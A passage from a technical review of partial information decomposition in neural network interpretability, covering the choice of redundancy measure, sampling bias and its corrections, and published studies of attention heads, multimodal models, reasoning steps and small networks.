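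They do not extend this correction to other targets, and they use two systems to show why no general rule could work. Each system has three sources with three bits each. The bits form three trios, each with one bit from every source, and each bit in a trio is the XOR of the other two. The target takes the first source's bit from one trio, the second source's bit from another and the third source's bit from the last.

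In one system the trios are independent, so the target has 3 bits of entropy. In the other, an extra constraint makes the third target bit the XOR of the first two, so the target has only 2 bits. In both systems, each target bit is available from one source alone and from the other two together, so Lyu and colleagues assign 1 bit to each of {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}. No formula could recover the joint information from the atoms, because the two systems have the same atoms but different joint information.

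The theorem depends on this way of assigning values, which gives each target bit its full entropy even when the other target bits determine it. Decompositions that satisfy the usual equations cannot assign identical atoms to the two systems, because their atoms sum to the joint information by construction. The example is therefore good evidence that the intuitive reading of the labels conflicts with additivity, but it does not refute measures such as I_min that only partly fit that reading.

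Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, propose measures that work without the lattice. For two sources, they replace S1 with a variable S1′ that has the same relation to the target but is independent of S2 once the target is given:

```
Unq1 = I(S1′;T|S2)
```

Unlike BROJA, the formula needs no optimisation. For three or more sources, the definitions cover only the unique information of each source relative to all the others and the synergy of the whole set, leaving the intermediate atoms undefined. A layer of neurons would then need one unique term per neuron instead of millions of atoms.

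Liardi and colleagues point out that the two-source formula can assign unique information to identical sources, which is a serious flaw in a method meant to find duplicate components. Suppose two heads have exactly the same output, which matches a fair coin 80% of the time. The formula replaces one head with a version whose errors are independent of the other's, and that version adds information about the coin. The formula therefore gives each head 0.182 bits of unique information, with 0.096 bits of redundancy and −0.182 bits of synergy.

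Liardi and colleagues also correct a lemma in an earlier paper by Lyu's group. The lemma states that symmetry, monotonicity, self-redundancy, invariance under relabelling and the independent identity property cannot all hold for three or more sources. Its proof also requires non-negative atoms, a condition the lemma omits. The lemma is false as stated, because Kolchinsky's redundancy function satisfies all five properties and produces negative atoms under Möbius inversion.

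The version of the proof in *Structural Impossibility* has the same gap. It adds six atoms of the XOR source copy to get 3 bits and concludes that the joint information must be at least 3 bits. That conclusion follows only if none of the remaining atoms is negative, and an atom of −1 bit resolves the contradiction. Adding non-negativity as an assumption gives the theorem of Matthias and colleagues.

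### Choosing a measure by purpose

Since no measure can have every property, Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing one based on the scientific question. For example, the sources may be the past states of two components and the target their joint future. If the components are independent and each preserves its own state, they should provide only unique information. Getting this result requires the independent identity property, which excludes I_min, MMI and shared exclusions. BROJA and I_dep remain available for two components.

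Non-negative atoms suit studies of information that someone could transmit or use, and pointwise measures suit studies of how observations change beliefs about particular outcomes. Dividing the redundancy about a complex target among its parts requires the chain rule, and of the 19 measures, only shared exclusions and the pointwise minimum satisfy it.

Liardi and colleagues distinguish cases in which the sources jointly produce the target from cases in which they are partial observations of it. Both occur in interpretability. Attention heads help produce a logit, but the true label of a review exists before the network reads it, so the heads only carry evidence about it. A measure that seems wrong in one case may be sensible in the other, so an objection based on how a gate produces its output may not apply to a study of labels.

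Continuity is important for noisy or limited data, because without it small errors in the probabilities can cause large jumps in the atoms. I_ccs and Kolchinsky's measure lack it, while BROJA, MMI and shared exclusions have it. Additivity helps when a researcher combines results from separate subsystems or different scales. Some measures work only for discrete variables, only for Gaussian ones, or only when every combination of values has a positive probability, which may rule them out regardless of their other properties.

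Liardi and colleagues base their advice only on the measures' formal properties and did not test how the measures perform on empirical data. A measure with the right properties for a question may therefore still be hard to estimate from a network's activations.

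## From activations to estimates

Every decomposition starts from probabilities, which a researcher estimates from the network's activations. The researcher must decide what to record, how to turn the recordings into variables and how to estimate their probabilities. These decisions can change the atoms as much as the choice of redundancy function can.

Suppose a researcher studies two attention heads in a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the correct next word is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". She runs the model on a set of such prompts, records both heads' outputs at the last token, and wants to know how information about the answer is divided between the heads.

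### What varies, and what becomes a variable

Mutual information requires a distribution, so something has to vary, such as the prompt, the position in a text or the time step of a process. If every prompt names Mary before John, a head that tracks the order of the names has a constant output and therefore zero information, even if it is important for other prompts. Tokens are easier to collect in large numbers than prompts, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so ten thousand tokens from 40 texts provide much less independent evidence than ten thousand separate prompts.

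Each head's output is a vector, often with 64 or 128 numbers. A researcher can summarize it by its projection onto one direction, by the cluster of similar vectors it belongs to, or by its length, as in the study of head outputs that Riedl and Rosas describe. Such a summary cannot increase the information one head carries about the target, but it can move information from one atom to another.

For example, let the first head's output have two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer depend on whether they agree. The second head copies the second coordinate. With non-negative atoms, the result depends on what she records from the first head:

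| Recorded from the first head | Unique to the first head | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of the whole vector | 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate only | 0 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | 0 | 0 |

The network is the same in all three rows. The first head's whole vector determines the answer, so the bit is unique to that head. The vector's first coordinate alone gives no information about the answer, but together with the second head it determines the answer, so the bit is synergistic. The vector's length never changes, so using it alone loses the bit.

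### Which answer is the target

The target can be the true answer, the model's own answer, the logit difference (here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John") or a later state of the network. If the target is the true answer, the atoms describe evidence that an observer could read from the heads, whether or not the model uses it. If it is the model's own answer, they describe the information the heads carry about the model's output, correct or not. For example, if a model calls every review positive, its answer has no entropy, so all the atoms for that target are zero, even if two of its heads together identify every negative review.

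The logit difference also measures how strongly the model prefers one name to the other. Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition*, part of the documentation for a set of interpretability tests, notes that the balance of synergy and redundancy depends on the choice of target. The logit difference captures what the heads share about the task, while the full set of logits also captures broader overlap. A later state of the network is usually the most detailed of the four targets.

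### Infinite information in a deterministic network

The logit difference is a continuous number that the network computes without randomness. If one continuous variable exactly determines another, knowing the first gives every digit of the second, so their mutual information is infinite. Suppose the target equals the first source, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dividing both into 8 equal bins gives 3 bits of mutual information, 16 bins give 4 bits, and 1,024 bins give 10. Each doubling of the number of bins adds one bit, so the result measures how fine the bins are.

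Adding noise makes the information finite, but then its value depends on the noise. For a Gaussian source with variance 1 and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the mutual information is

```
I(S;T) = 1/2 · log2( 1 + 1/σ² )
```

This is 3.33 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.64 bits for σ = 0.01. Such a figure is meaningful only if the noise level is justified, for example as the smallest difference in activation that matters for later layers.

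When the target is discrete, such as the correct name, the information about it can't exceed its entropy. But at full precision, a deterministic network usually gives every prompt in a finite list a slightly different activation, so either head's activation identifies the prompt, and with it the answer. If the atoms are non-negative, all the information must then be redundant, and the same would hold for almost any pair of heads. The researcher therefore has to coarsen the activations, and her results apply only at the resolution she chose.

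### Forty prompts in 64 cells

The script documented in Mechanistic Validity sorts each component's activations into quantile bins, which each hold the same number of prompts. It uses 8 bins by default, and the example command runs indirect object identification with 40 prompts. The following illustrative calculation uses these settings and assumes that the logit difference also has 8 bins. It is not output from the script.

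Each bin of each variable then holds 5 prompts, and the target has an entropy of 3 bits. The two heads have 8 · 8 = 64 combinations of bins, and the 40 prompts can fill at most 40 of them. A plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Under this estimate, a combination that contains only one prompt predicts the target perfectly, because the data contain no other outcome for it.

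Now let the heads and the logit difference be completely unrelated. Random assignment spreads the 40 prompts over about 32 combinations on average, and about 25 prompts have a combination to themselves. Averaging over all such random assignments gives these plug-in estimates, in bits:

| Quantity | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| I(S1;T) | 0 | 1.07 |
| I(S2;T) | 0 | 1.07 |
| I(S1,S2;T) | 0 | 2.65 |
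| Redundancy under MMI | 0 | 1.07 |
| Synergy under MMI | 0 | 1.58 |

The last two rows apply the MMI rule to the averages above them. The joint estimate is close to its ceiling of 3 bits even though the heads carry no information. Changing the redundancy function does not help, because the estimated co-information is 1.07 + 1.07 − 2.65 = −0.51 bits, so every non-negative decomposition gives at least 0.51 bits of synergy. Van Santen and colleagues treat such bounds as the most secure claims available because they require no choice of measure, but the bounds still require accurate estimates of mutual information.

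Increasing the number of bins to 40 per head would give every prompt its own bin. Each head alone would then appear to provide 3 bits of information, and the spurious synergy would become 3 bits of spurious redundancy.

The documentation also leaves the redundancy function unclear. The A08 page specifies four non-negative atoms but no function. Mechanistic Validity's *C04 — Partial Information Decomposition*, which covers a script with the same file name, gives I_min as the measure and replaces the bins with the KSG estimator. KSG infers mutual information from the distances between neighbouring samples. It ordinarily returns a single average, whereas I_min needs a separate amount for each target value, and the page does not explain how the script obtains these. Mechanistic Validity's *C01 — Mutual Information* mentions both KSG and binning. Mechanistic Validity's *Information-Theoretic Evidence*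 warns that simple estimators have a high bias on network activations and that two common neural estimators, MINE and InfoNCE, provide only bounds. Anyone who reports atoms from this tool should therefore check the code and state the measure, the estimator and the number of prompts.

### Why the error favours synergy

Random fluctuations in a small sample make variables look more dependent than they are, so plug-in estimates of mutual information are too high on average. The bias depends on the number of cells in the table. For unrelated variables with L values each and a large number N of samples, it is approximately

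```
one source:      (L − 1)² / (2N · ln 2)
both sources:    (L² − 1)(L − 1) / (2N · ln 2)
co-information:  −(L − 1)³ / (2N · ln 2)
```

The third line is twice the first minus the second. With 8 bins and 2,048 prompts, the bias is 0.017 bits for one head, 0.155 for the pair and −0.121 for the co-information. The negative co-information bias can be mistaken for a small amount of synergy, even with this many prompts. At 40 prompts the approximation fails, because it predicts a joint bias of almost 8 bits for a target with only 3 bits of entropy.

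*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (2026) examines sampling bias in the individual atoms, mainly with BROJA, in simulated neural recordings. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of this bias in PID. BROJA's synergy is the joint information minus the union information. Estimating the joint information requires a table of all three variables. The union information depends only on the two smaller source–target tables, so its bias is much smaller, and subtracting it does not cancel the bias in the joint information.

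If the target has S values, each source has R, and there are N samples, the synergy bias grows in proportion to S·R²/N, and the redundancy bias at most in proportion to S·R/N. Lorenz and colleagues found the same imbalance with I_min and MMI. With a few dozen samples, which is typical of neuroscience experiments, the bias could exceed the quantity being measured. In some simulations, the true redundancy was larger than the true synergy, but the uncorrected estimates reversed the order.

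The bias of discrete estimates is also larger when the sources have less information about the target, which is a problem for comparisons between layers. If heads in an early layer have little information about the answer and heads in a later layer have a lot, the estimate for the early layer will contain more spurious synergy with the same number of prompts and bins.

### Shuffling and subsampling

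A simple control is to shuffle the target values among the prompts and repeat the calculation. Shuffling removes any real relation between the heads and the target but keeps the number of prompts, the bins and the relation between the heads. In the example with 40 prompts, shuffled data would again give about 2.65 bits of joint information, which would show that the original figure was an artefact. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a distribution to compare with the observed atoms.

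Subtracting the shuffled average from the observed value corrects the bias approximately. Because shuffled data contain no information and low information means a larger bias, this usually subtracts too much from a discrete synergy estimate. Quadratic extrapolation avoids the shuffle. It computes each atom on all the samples, on half and on a quarter, fits a curve in 1/N, and reads off the value for infinitely many samples:

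```
corrected = ( 8 · all − 6 · half + quarter ) / 3
```

For instance, if the synergy is 0.19 bits with all samples, 0.30 with half and 0.58 with a quarter, the corrected value is 0.10 bits. Lorenz and colleagues found that this method usually leaves synergy slightly too high, so the two corrections roughly bracket the true value. They recommend a merged correction that combines both, with weights fitted on simulated data.

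Both basic corrections worked well when N was greater than 4·S·R². With 8 bins for every variable, that means more than 4 · 8 · 64 = 2,048 prompts, about fifty times the 40 in the example command. Forty prompts meet the condition only with two bins per variable. In simulations with 512 samples, the merged correction kept estimates accurate up to six bins, while uncorrected estimates had small errors only with two. Lorenz and colleagues tested the corrections on simulations and on recordings from mice, monkeys and humans, so we don't yet know how well the fitted weights suit activations from a language model.

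A full shuffle tests only whether the heads have any information about the target. Synergy above the shuffled level may still come from independent errors alone. The researcher can check this by shuffling one head's activations among prompts with the same target value, which keeps each head's relation to the target but makes the heads independent once the target is known. If the synergy stays the same, independent errors are enough to explain it.

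Time-ordered samples need a different control, because shuffling individual time steps also destroys each component's dependence on its own past. For this reason, an experiment with groups of language-model agents, described by Riedl and Rosas, used an additional null model. It also repeated the analysis with two redundancy measures.

### Estimators and their assumptions

For variables with few values, convex solvers find the BROJA minimum from a table of frequencies. Three variables with 8 bins each give 8³ = 512 probabilities to adjust, which is a small problem for a computer. Even if the solver finds the exact minimum for the table, sampling bias remains because the frequencies in the table may differ from the true probabilities.

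Gaussian methods replace the table with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together. Mutual information then has a closed formula based on determinants:

```
I(S;T) = 1/2 · log2( det Σ_S · det Σ_T / det Σ_ST )
```

Gaussian methods can handle whole vectors without binning them, but they miss relations such as XOR. Lorenz and colleagues report that a Gaussian decomposition of discrete data can find synergy or redundancy where there is clearly none.

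Estimates from covariance matrices have their own sampling bias. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023), by Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, introduced a correction that scales the union information down by the same proportion as the joint information. Lorenz and colleagues found that the union information has a much smaller bias than the joint information, so the correction makes it too low. Synergy and redundancy are both calculated by subtracting the union information, so they come out too high. In their simulations, the remaining error reached 30 to 40% of the true joint information.

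Their alternative estimates the bias on data generated from the fitted Gaussian model and averages the result with a shuffle correction. The remaining errors were negligible when the number of samples exceeded 12 times the number of dimensions of each variable. For variables with 128 dimensions each, that means more than 1,536 prompts.

The correction from Venkatesh and colleagues could also produce negative atoms, so they clip the union information to its theoretical limits. A zero in their results may therefore come from the clipping. For instance, if clipping raises the union information to the limit set by the stronger source, the weaker source's unique information becomes exactly zero.

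*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) derives determinant formulas for any number of Gaussian sources. Earlier closed formulas for Gaussian PID covered only two. Shared exclusions also has a continuous version for any number of sources, which uses neighbouring samples or smoothed densities instead of a formula. The idea is to find samples close to the observed one in S1 or in S2 and check how the target behaves among them. This avoids both binning and the Gaussian assumption, but in many dimensions few samples are close to one another.

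Nearest-neighbour estimators also remain biased. *Synergy and Redundancy Dominated Effects in Time Series via Transfer Entropy Decompositions* (2022) notes that the bias of KSG-type estimators depends on the dimension of the variables, so subtracting the information in a small set of variables from that in a larger one leaves an error. The paper conditions the smaller term on an extra variable from the signal's distant past, which should be irrelevant, so that both terms have the same dimension and similar biases. The same method would suit comparing one head with a pair of heads.

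Neural estimators approximate the BROJA minimum from samples. In 2021, Pakman and colleagues published one for continuous variables. It uses copulas, which describe the dependence between variables separately from each variable's own distribution, and it can require a lot of computation in many dimensions. In 2023, Liang and colleagues proposed BATCH, which works with long vectors as sources but requires a target with a limited number of values.

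BATCH works on small batches of samples. Two neural networks score every pairing of a sample from one source with a sample from the other, separately for each target value. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm rescales the rows and columns of these scores until the pairings preserve each source's relation to the target. Gradient descent then changes the networks to lower the joint information, and these steps repeat. If training stops before it reaches the minimum, the union information is too high, which makes synergy and redundancy too low and both unique terms too high. Sampling bias, by contrast, makes synergy too high.

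### Image and text in 26 models

Xiu and colleagues used BATCH to study models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the mean image-token vector and the mean text-token vector at the input. The target is the model's own answer, so the atoms do not depend on whether that answer is correct. They analyzed 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four datasets.

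For every question, each model runs three times: with both inputs, with noise in place of the text, and with noise in place of the image. The noise has the same mean and spread in each dimension as real embeddings. Xiu and colleagues convert the model's scores for the options into probabilities. If the scores add up to less than 0.3, they assume the model has no preference and assign equal probabilities. They train the estimator on three quarters of each dataset and compute the atoms on the remaining 500 to 1,083 questions.

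Redundancy and unique visual information were small in most cases, so the study concentrates on synergy and unique language information. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. It was lower on Reefknot, about relations between objects, and on the medical questions of PMC-VQA, where language contributed more. The next table gives the rank correlations with synergy across the 26 models:

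| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.400 |

The correlation of 0.357 on Reefknot is not statistically significant. Model families also differed consistently. InternVL and Qwen-VL models had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on language. Larger models often had more synergy than smaller ones in the same family, but from Qwen2.5-VL's 3-billion-parameter version to its 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points while the share of synergy fell by 6.3.

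Xiu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer, to convert the states of intermediate layers into answers. They left out two of the six models because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions for them. Synergy typically appeared in the middle and later layers and jumped at the last one. When they retrained LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while the model learned to align image and text representations, and rose once it trained on instructions about images. The component that grew most was synergy in the 7-billion-parameter version and unique language information in the 13-billion-parameter version.

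Part of this pattern follows from the design. The text contains the question and the options, so a model given only the image has no information about what the letters A to D stand for and can hardly favour the right one, whatever it recognises in the picture. Image information that is useful only with the question therefore counts as synergy. The correlation with image removal is also less independent than it looks, because the synergy value is calculated partly from the run without the image.

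A run with noise also differs from the conditional probability in the equations for the atoms, which averages over the real inputs that could accompany an image. For example, the paper reports 0.57 of unique visual information for a question on which Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version, given only the image, rates all four options equally. The atoms for that question add up to 2.44, although average information about a choice among four options cannot exceed 2 bits. Values for a single question can exceed that limit, but they are then not the ordinary atoms for a whole distribution. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their unimodal runs are approximate and that the results are correlational.

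The robustness tests on four models varied the confidence threshold and the method of summarizing the token vectors. On PMC-VQA, unique language information was identical to three decimals in every test. On MMBench, synergy changed by at most 0.024. These results support the comparison between models, but such exact agreement may also mean that the estimates depend mainly on the answer probabilities and hardly on the source vectors.

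### Steps in written reasoning

SLIDER, the method from Halder and colleagues, decomposes information in a model's written reasoning. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. A single solution provides only one sample, so another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the problem and its solution with different numbers, up to 50 times. A small text encoder turns each step and each answer into a vector. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into 10 clusters, and a convex solver computes the BROJA atoms from the cluster frequencies. SLIDER then scores how repetitive the current step is:

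```
Step-RRI = Red − η · max{ Unq(current step), Syn }
```

The factor η is at least 1. A positive score marks a step as repetitive, and the score for the whole solution is the number of repetitive steps. On PRMBench, a dataset in which people labelled redundant steps, the method classified 61.9% of steps correctly. Classifying steps by their cosine similarity to the earlier text was 51.6% accurate, and classifying them by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty about the next token was 48.4% accurate.

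On grade-school mathematics problems, the whole-solution score had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 with reasoning length in three models, after averaging over solutions of similar length. A count of repetitive steps can increase simply because a solution has more steps, so these correlations are weak evidence that repetition causes longer reasoning. Halder and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on solutions with lower or higher scores. Training on lower-scoring solutions led to shorter reasoning, and accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5% throughout. Those solutions also tend to be shorter, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

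The sample size is a concern too. With 10 clusters per variable, the rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 4 · 10 · 100 = 4,000 samples, but the main pipeline used about 50 variants per problem. Halder and colleagues used 1,000 variants for a few detailed examples. In one of these, James runs x miles a day on five days a week at 10 miles an hour, and the model works out how many hours he runs. Only x changes between variants. The table shows the published atoms for the fifth step, in which the model checks its result by a different route. The last column is calculated from these atoms with η = 1.25, the study's value for this problem.

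| Clusters | Redundancy | Unique to step 5 | Synergy | Step-RRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.008 |

Halder and colleagues conclude that the overall trends are stable, and redundancy is indeed the largest atom in each row. But the score changes sign at 20 clusters, so the same step counts as repetitive with 10 or 15 clusters but not with 20.

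The correct decomposition of this example is also known when the numbers are kept at full precision. The number of hours is x/2, and the first step already states x. Every later step that contains a number calculated from x also determines the answer, so all the information is redundant, with no unique information or synergy. SLIDER assigns 0.71 bits of unique information to the fourth step, where the model first writes down the result. This matches what a reader would call progress, because the answer is easier to recover from the encoding once it appears in the text. The atoms therefore measure the information about the numbers that remains after encoding and clustering, and a different encoder could give a different decomposition of the same solution.

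## Findings on neurons and layers in small networks

Small networks avoid some of the estimation problems that affect language models. A network that computes a logic gate has only four possible inputs, so a researcher can record every activation pattern it produces. Some studies train networks whose neurons have only a few activation levels, which keeps the mutual information finite. Researchers must still choose a redundancy function, and several published findings depend on that choice.

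### Pairs of neurons during training

*The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, 2017) is an early study of hidden neurons during the training of generative networks, which learn to produce data like their training examples. In a short first phase, the neurons learned redundant information about the target. In the second, they specialised, and each learned unique information. In smaller networks, individual neurons also learned more specific information about certain features.

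Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, later criticised analysing only pairs of neurons from a larger layer. Information that seems to require both neurons of a pair may be available from a third neuron alone, and analysing pairs misses any information that requires three or more neurons. The second problem is worst early in training, because Ehrlich and colleagues found that much of the label information was spread over several neurons at that stage. The change from redundant to unique information in pairs may therefore look different for a whole layer.

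### Several tasks in ten-neuron layers

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. The sources are two neurons in a layer, and the target is the joint state of the whole next layer. They report atoms averaged over pairs, as shares of the mutual information. They used MMI throughout and repeated most analyses with I_min, which gave similar results with slightly less synergy. Their preprint (2022) already contained the main results. The journal version adds checks with twice as many neurons and with four other binning methods, which gave qualitatively the same results.

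The first networks learned either XOR or a COPY gate, whose output repeats the first of its two inputs. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off each neuron with a probability of up to 0.5 at each training step. Dropout raised the redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates. Proca and colleagues explain that a network that may lose any neuron has to store important information in several neurons.

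Proca and colleagues also decomposed the information that the two inputs provide about the first hidden layer. Dropout reduced both the redundancy and the synergy of the inputs in COPY networks, but not in XOR networks. If the four input combinations are equally frequent and the first layer preserves both inputs, the system is the two-bit copy, which has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy under MMI and I_min. Both atoms fall to zero once the layer discards the second input. Under BROJA, the same change would be a loss of 1 bit of unique information. Proca and colleagues are right that dropout removes irrelevant input, but which atoms change as a result depends on the definition used.

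In a second set of experiments, agents learned by trial and error in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment. The barriers around an agent encoded the inputs of a logic gate (a wall for 0, a cardboard box for 1), and the gate's output determined whether the reward was in front of or behind the agent. Synergy rose when agents that had learned a two-input XOR moved on to a three-input version, although they did not master it. It did not rise when the task stayed the same and the agents only had to walk further. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy increases when a network has to integrate an additional source of information.

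The third set used recurrent networks, whose hidden layer receives its own previous state as input. The networks had to decide which of two stimuli was stronger, and the stimuli could arrive through either of two groups of inputs, called modalities. Each network learned two tasks, which used the same modality or different ones. Training either alternated between the tasks or finished one before starting the other. When the tasks used different modalities, alternating training led to higher accuracy and more synergy, while sequential training made the networks partly forget the first task. The order of training made little difference when both tasks used the same modality. Among the networks with alternating training, those that used both modalities had more synergy than those that used one.

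Proca and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy supports flexible learning. In their account, a network that assigns separate neurons to each task uses unique information, and one that reuses the same neurons in combination uses synergy. MMI cannot test this account. Suppose one neuron serves each of two equally frequent tasks. It outputs the correct choice, left or right, on trials of its own task and stays silent on the others, like the earlier pair of heads that took turns outputting a review's label:

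| Neurons | Redundancy | Unique, each neuron | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both output the choice on every trial | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One neuron for each task | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Synergy rises from zero to half a bit because the neurons divide the tasks between them, even though nothing combines their signals as XOR does. BROJA gives the same values as MMI, so switching to it would not remove this synergy. Decomposing the trials of each task separately would, because the silent neuron then carries no information. The observed rise in synergy may come from integration, but it is equally consistent with specialisation, which Proca and colleagues contrast with integration.

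They also tested how much the networks depend on synergistic neurons. In the logic-gate networks, they averaged each neuron's synergy with every other neuron in its layer. They then set the outputs of more and more neurons to zero, without retraining, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Performance fell more when they removed the most synergistic neurons first, especially for XOR. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, while XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons even when trained with dropout.

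A neuron that outputs zero for every input has no synergy with any other neuron, and removing it changes nothing. The synergy ranking may therefore partly separate active neurons from inactive ones. Proca and colleagues list the amount of information that synergistic neurons hold as a possible explanation. A second ranking by total mutual information would help test this explanation, although the atoms need not determine the effect of an ablation.

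### How many neurons must be read together

Ehrlich and colleagues included all the neurons of a layer in a single decomposition and summarised the result in one number. Their representational complexity, C, is the number of neurons that one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the target. For an atom with the collection α, let m(α) be the size of the smallest group in α. The atom {3}{12} has m = 1, because source 3 alone provides it, and {12}{13} has m = 2. C is the average of m, weighted by the size of the atoms:

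```
C = ( 1 / I(S1,...,Sn;T) ) · sum over α of  atom(α) · m(α)
```

With two sources, only the synergy has m = 2, so C = 1 + Syn / I(S1,S2;T).

Ehrlich and colleagues chose shared exclusions as the redundancy function. In one of their examples, four binary neurons encode four labels, with two identical neurons for each of two bits. The duplicates do not affect C, so it is 1 + 0.415/2 = 1.21, as for the two-bit copy. If each neuron instead fires for just one label (one-hot coding), C is exactly 1. Ehrlich and colleagues say the measure can be used with other redundancy functions, but the next table shows how much the values can change.

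| Code for four equally likely labels | Shared exclusions | I_min | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each label | 1 | 1 | 1.84 |
| One neuron for each of two bits | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The one-hot code is simpler than the two-bit code under shared exclusions and I_min, but more complex under MMI, because a single one-hot neuron provides only 0.811 of the 2 bits on average. Arguably, the two-bit code should have a complexity of 1, the value BROJA gives, since each bit can be read from a single neuron.

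C also depends on the number of activation levels. For the XOR of two binary neurons, the shared-exclusions measure gives 0.415 bits of synergy and so a C of only 1.42, although neither neuron alone provides any information about the XOR. Ehrlich and colleagues calculated a C of 1.89 for two neurons with eight levels each, where the target is the XOR of whether each neuron is above a threshold.

Their main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network had three layers of five neurons, the largest size for which a full decomposition was practical. Each neuron had eight activation levels during both training and analysis, so the researchers did not have to bin the activations afterwards. The target was the true digit. Over 20 training runs, C decreased during training and from each of these layers to the next. The same happened in two five-neuron layers of a convolutional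 network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In that network, C stayed level until about the tenth pass through the data and then fell to nearly 1.

The output format does not explain the decrease in the hidden layers' complexity. The output had one neuron for each digit, and the hidden layers might have been approaching that format. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks to output the digit as a binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46. The complexity of the hidden layers rose briefly and then fell below that value.

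The decrease in C from layer to layer is less certain. Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with a similar average based only on ordinary entropies, adapted from work by Reing and colleagues. This average fell early in training but did not decrease from layer to layer. The local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many parameters describe the activations near a given point, also fell during training but showed no consistent order among the layers. Neither alternative measures quite the same thing as C, and the intrinsic dimension ignores the label.

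The networks also learned randomly shuffled labels by memorising the training images. C then remained much higher on test images than on training images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that this gap may help to explain overfitting, but they draw no firm conclusions from it. Random labels on test images have no real relation to the activations, so any label information found there is sampling bias. This bias favours synergy, so a high C should be expected on test images regardless of the representation.

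For wider layers, neurons can be merged into groups of d, with each group treated as one source. The true complexity has been proven to lie between the value for the groups and d times that value. If pairs of neurons give 1.3, for example, the true value is between 1.3 and 2.6. For large layers, the bounds become too loose to be useful. Choosing a few neurons at random gives no bound, because the result can be too high or too low.

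C also does not distinguish redundant from unique information, since single neurons provide both. It is 1 if five neurons all hold the same bit, in which case any four could be removed without losing information. It can also be 1 if each neuron holds information that the others lack, in which case removing any neuron would lose information.

### The balance of redundancy and synergy from entropies alone

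Other summaries need no redundancy function. The O-information extends co-information to larger groups. For n variables Z1 to Zn, of which the label is one, it is

```
Ω = (n − 2) · H(Z1,...,Zn)
    + sum over j of [ H(Zj) − H(all variables except Zj) ]
```

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. With two neurons and a label, Ω equals the co-information. Unlike interaction information, Ω distinguishes three copies of a bit (+2) from the parity of three bits (−2).

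In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) applied O-information to 20 networks trained on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They estimated entropies with a Gaussian copula, which transforms each variable to a bell-shaped distribution and then uses the entropy formula for Gaussian data. In each layer they searched for the groups of neurons with the highest and lowest O-information, trying all 38,760 groups of six and then enlarging the best group one neuron at a time. The first layer was mainly redundant and the last mainly synergistic. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early neurons detect shared features such as edges, while late neurons specialise for the classification.

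Because Ω treats the label like any other variable, it also counts dependence unrelated to the task. For example, three neurons that copy the same coin flip, together with an unrelated label, have an O-information of +1 bit. The redundancy of the first layer may therefore reflect correlations between neurons that carry little information about the digit. Also, if the label enters the copula as a number from 0 to 9, as the published method suggests, the calculation treats a 3 as closer to a 4 than to an 8, and assigning different numbers to the digits could change the result.

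Clauw and colleagues then tested whether the synergistic groups were important. They reset the network to its initial weights and retrained only the neurons of the most synergistic group in each layer. Accuracy dropped less than with randomly chosen neurons or with neurons ranked by their individual mutual information with the label. Retraining avoids a problem with simple ablation, which gives the remaining neurons inputs unlike those they were trained on. But ranking neurons individually can select several that duplicate one another, whereas the O-information is computed for a whole group. The test may therefore show the benefit of choosing neurons jointly more than the importance of synergy. A comparison with the most redundant group would have been more informative.

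Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, keep the label as the target. They call a sum of atoms a Shannon invariant if ordinary entropies determine its value, so that it is the same under every redundancy function. One of their two main examples is the average degree of redundancy, r, which is the average number of single sources that provide a piece of information. The other is the average degree of vulnerability, v, the average number of sources without which the information would be lost:

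```
r = [ sum over i of  I(Si;T) ] / I(S1,...,Sn;T)
v = [ sum over i of  I(Si;T | all other sources) ] / I(S1,...,Sn;T)
```

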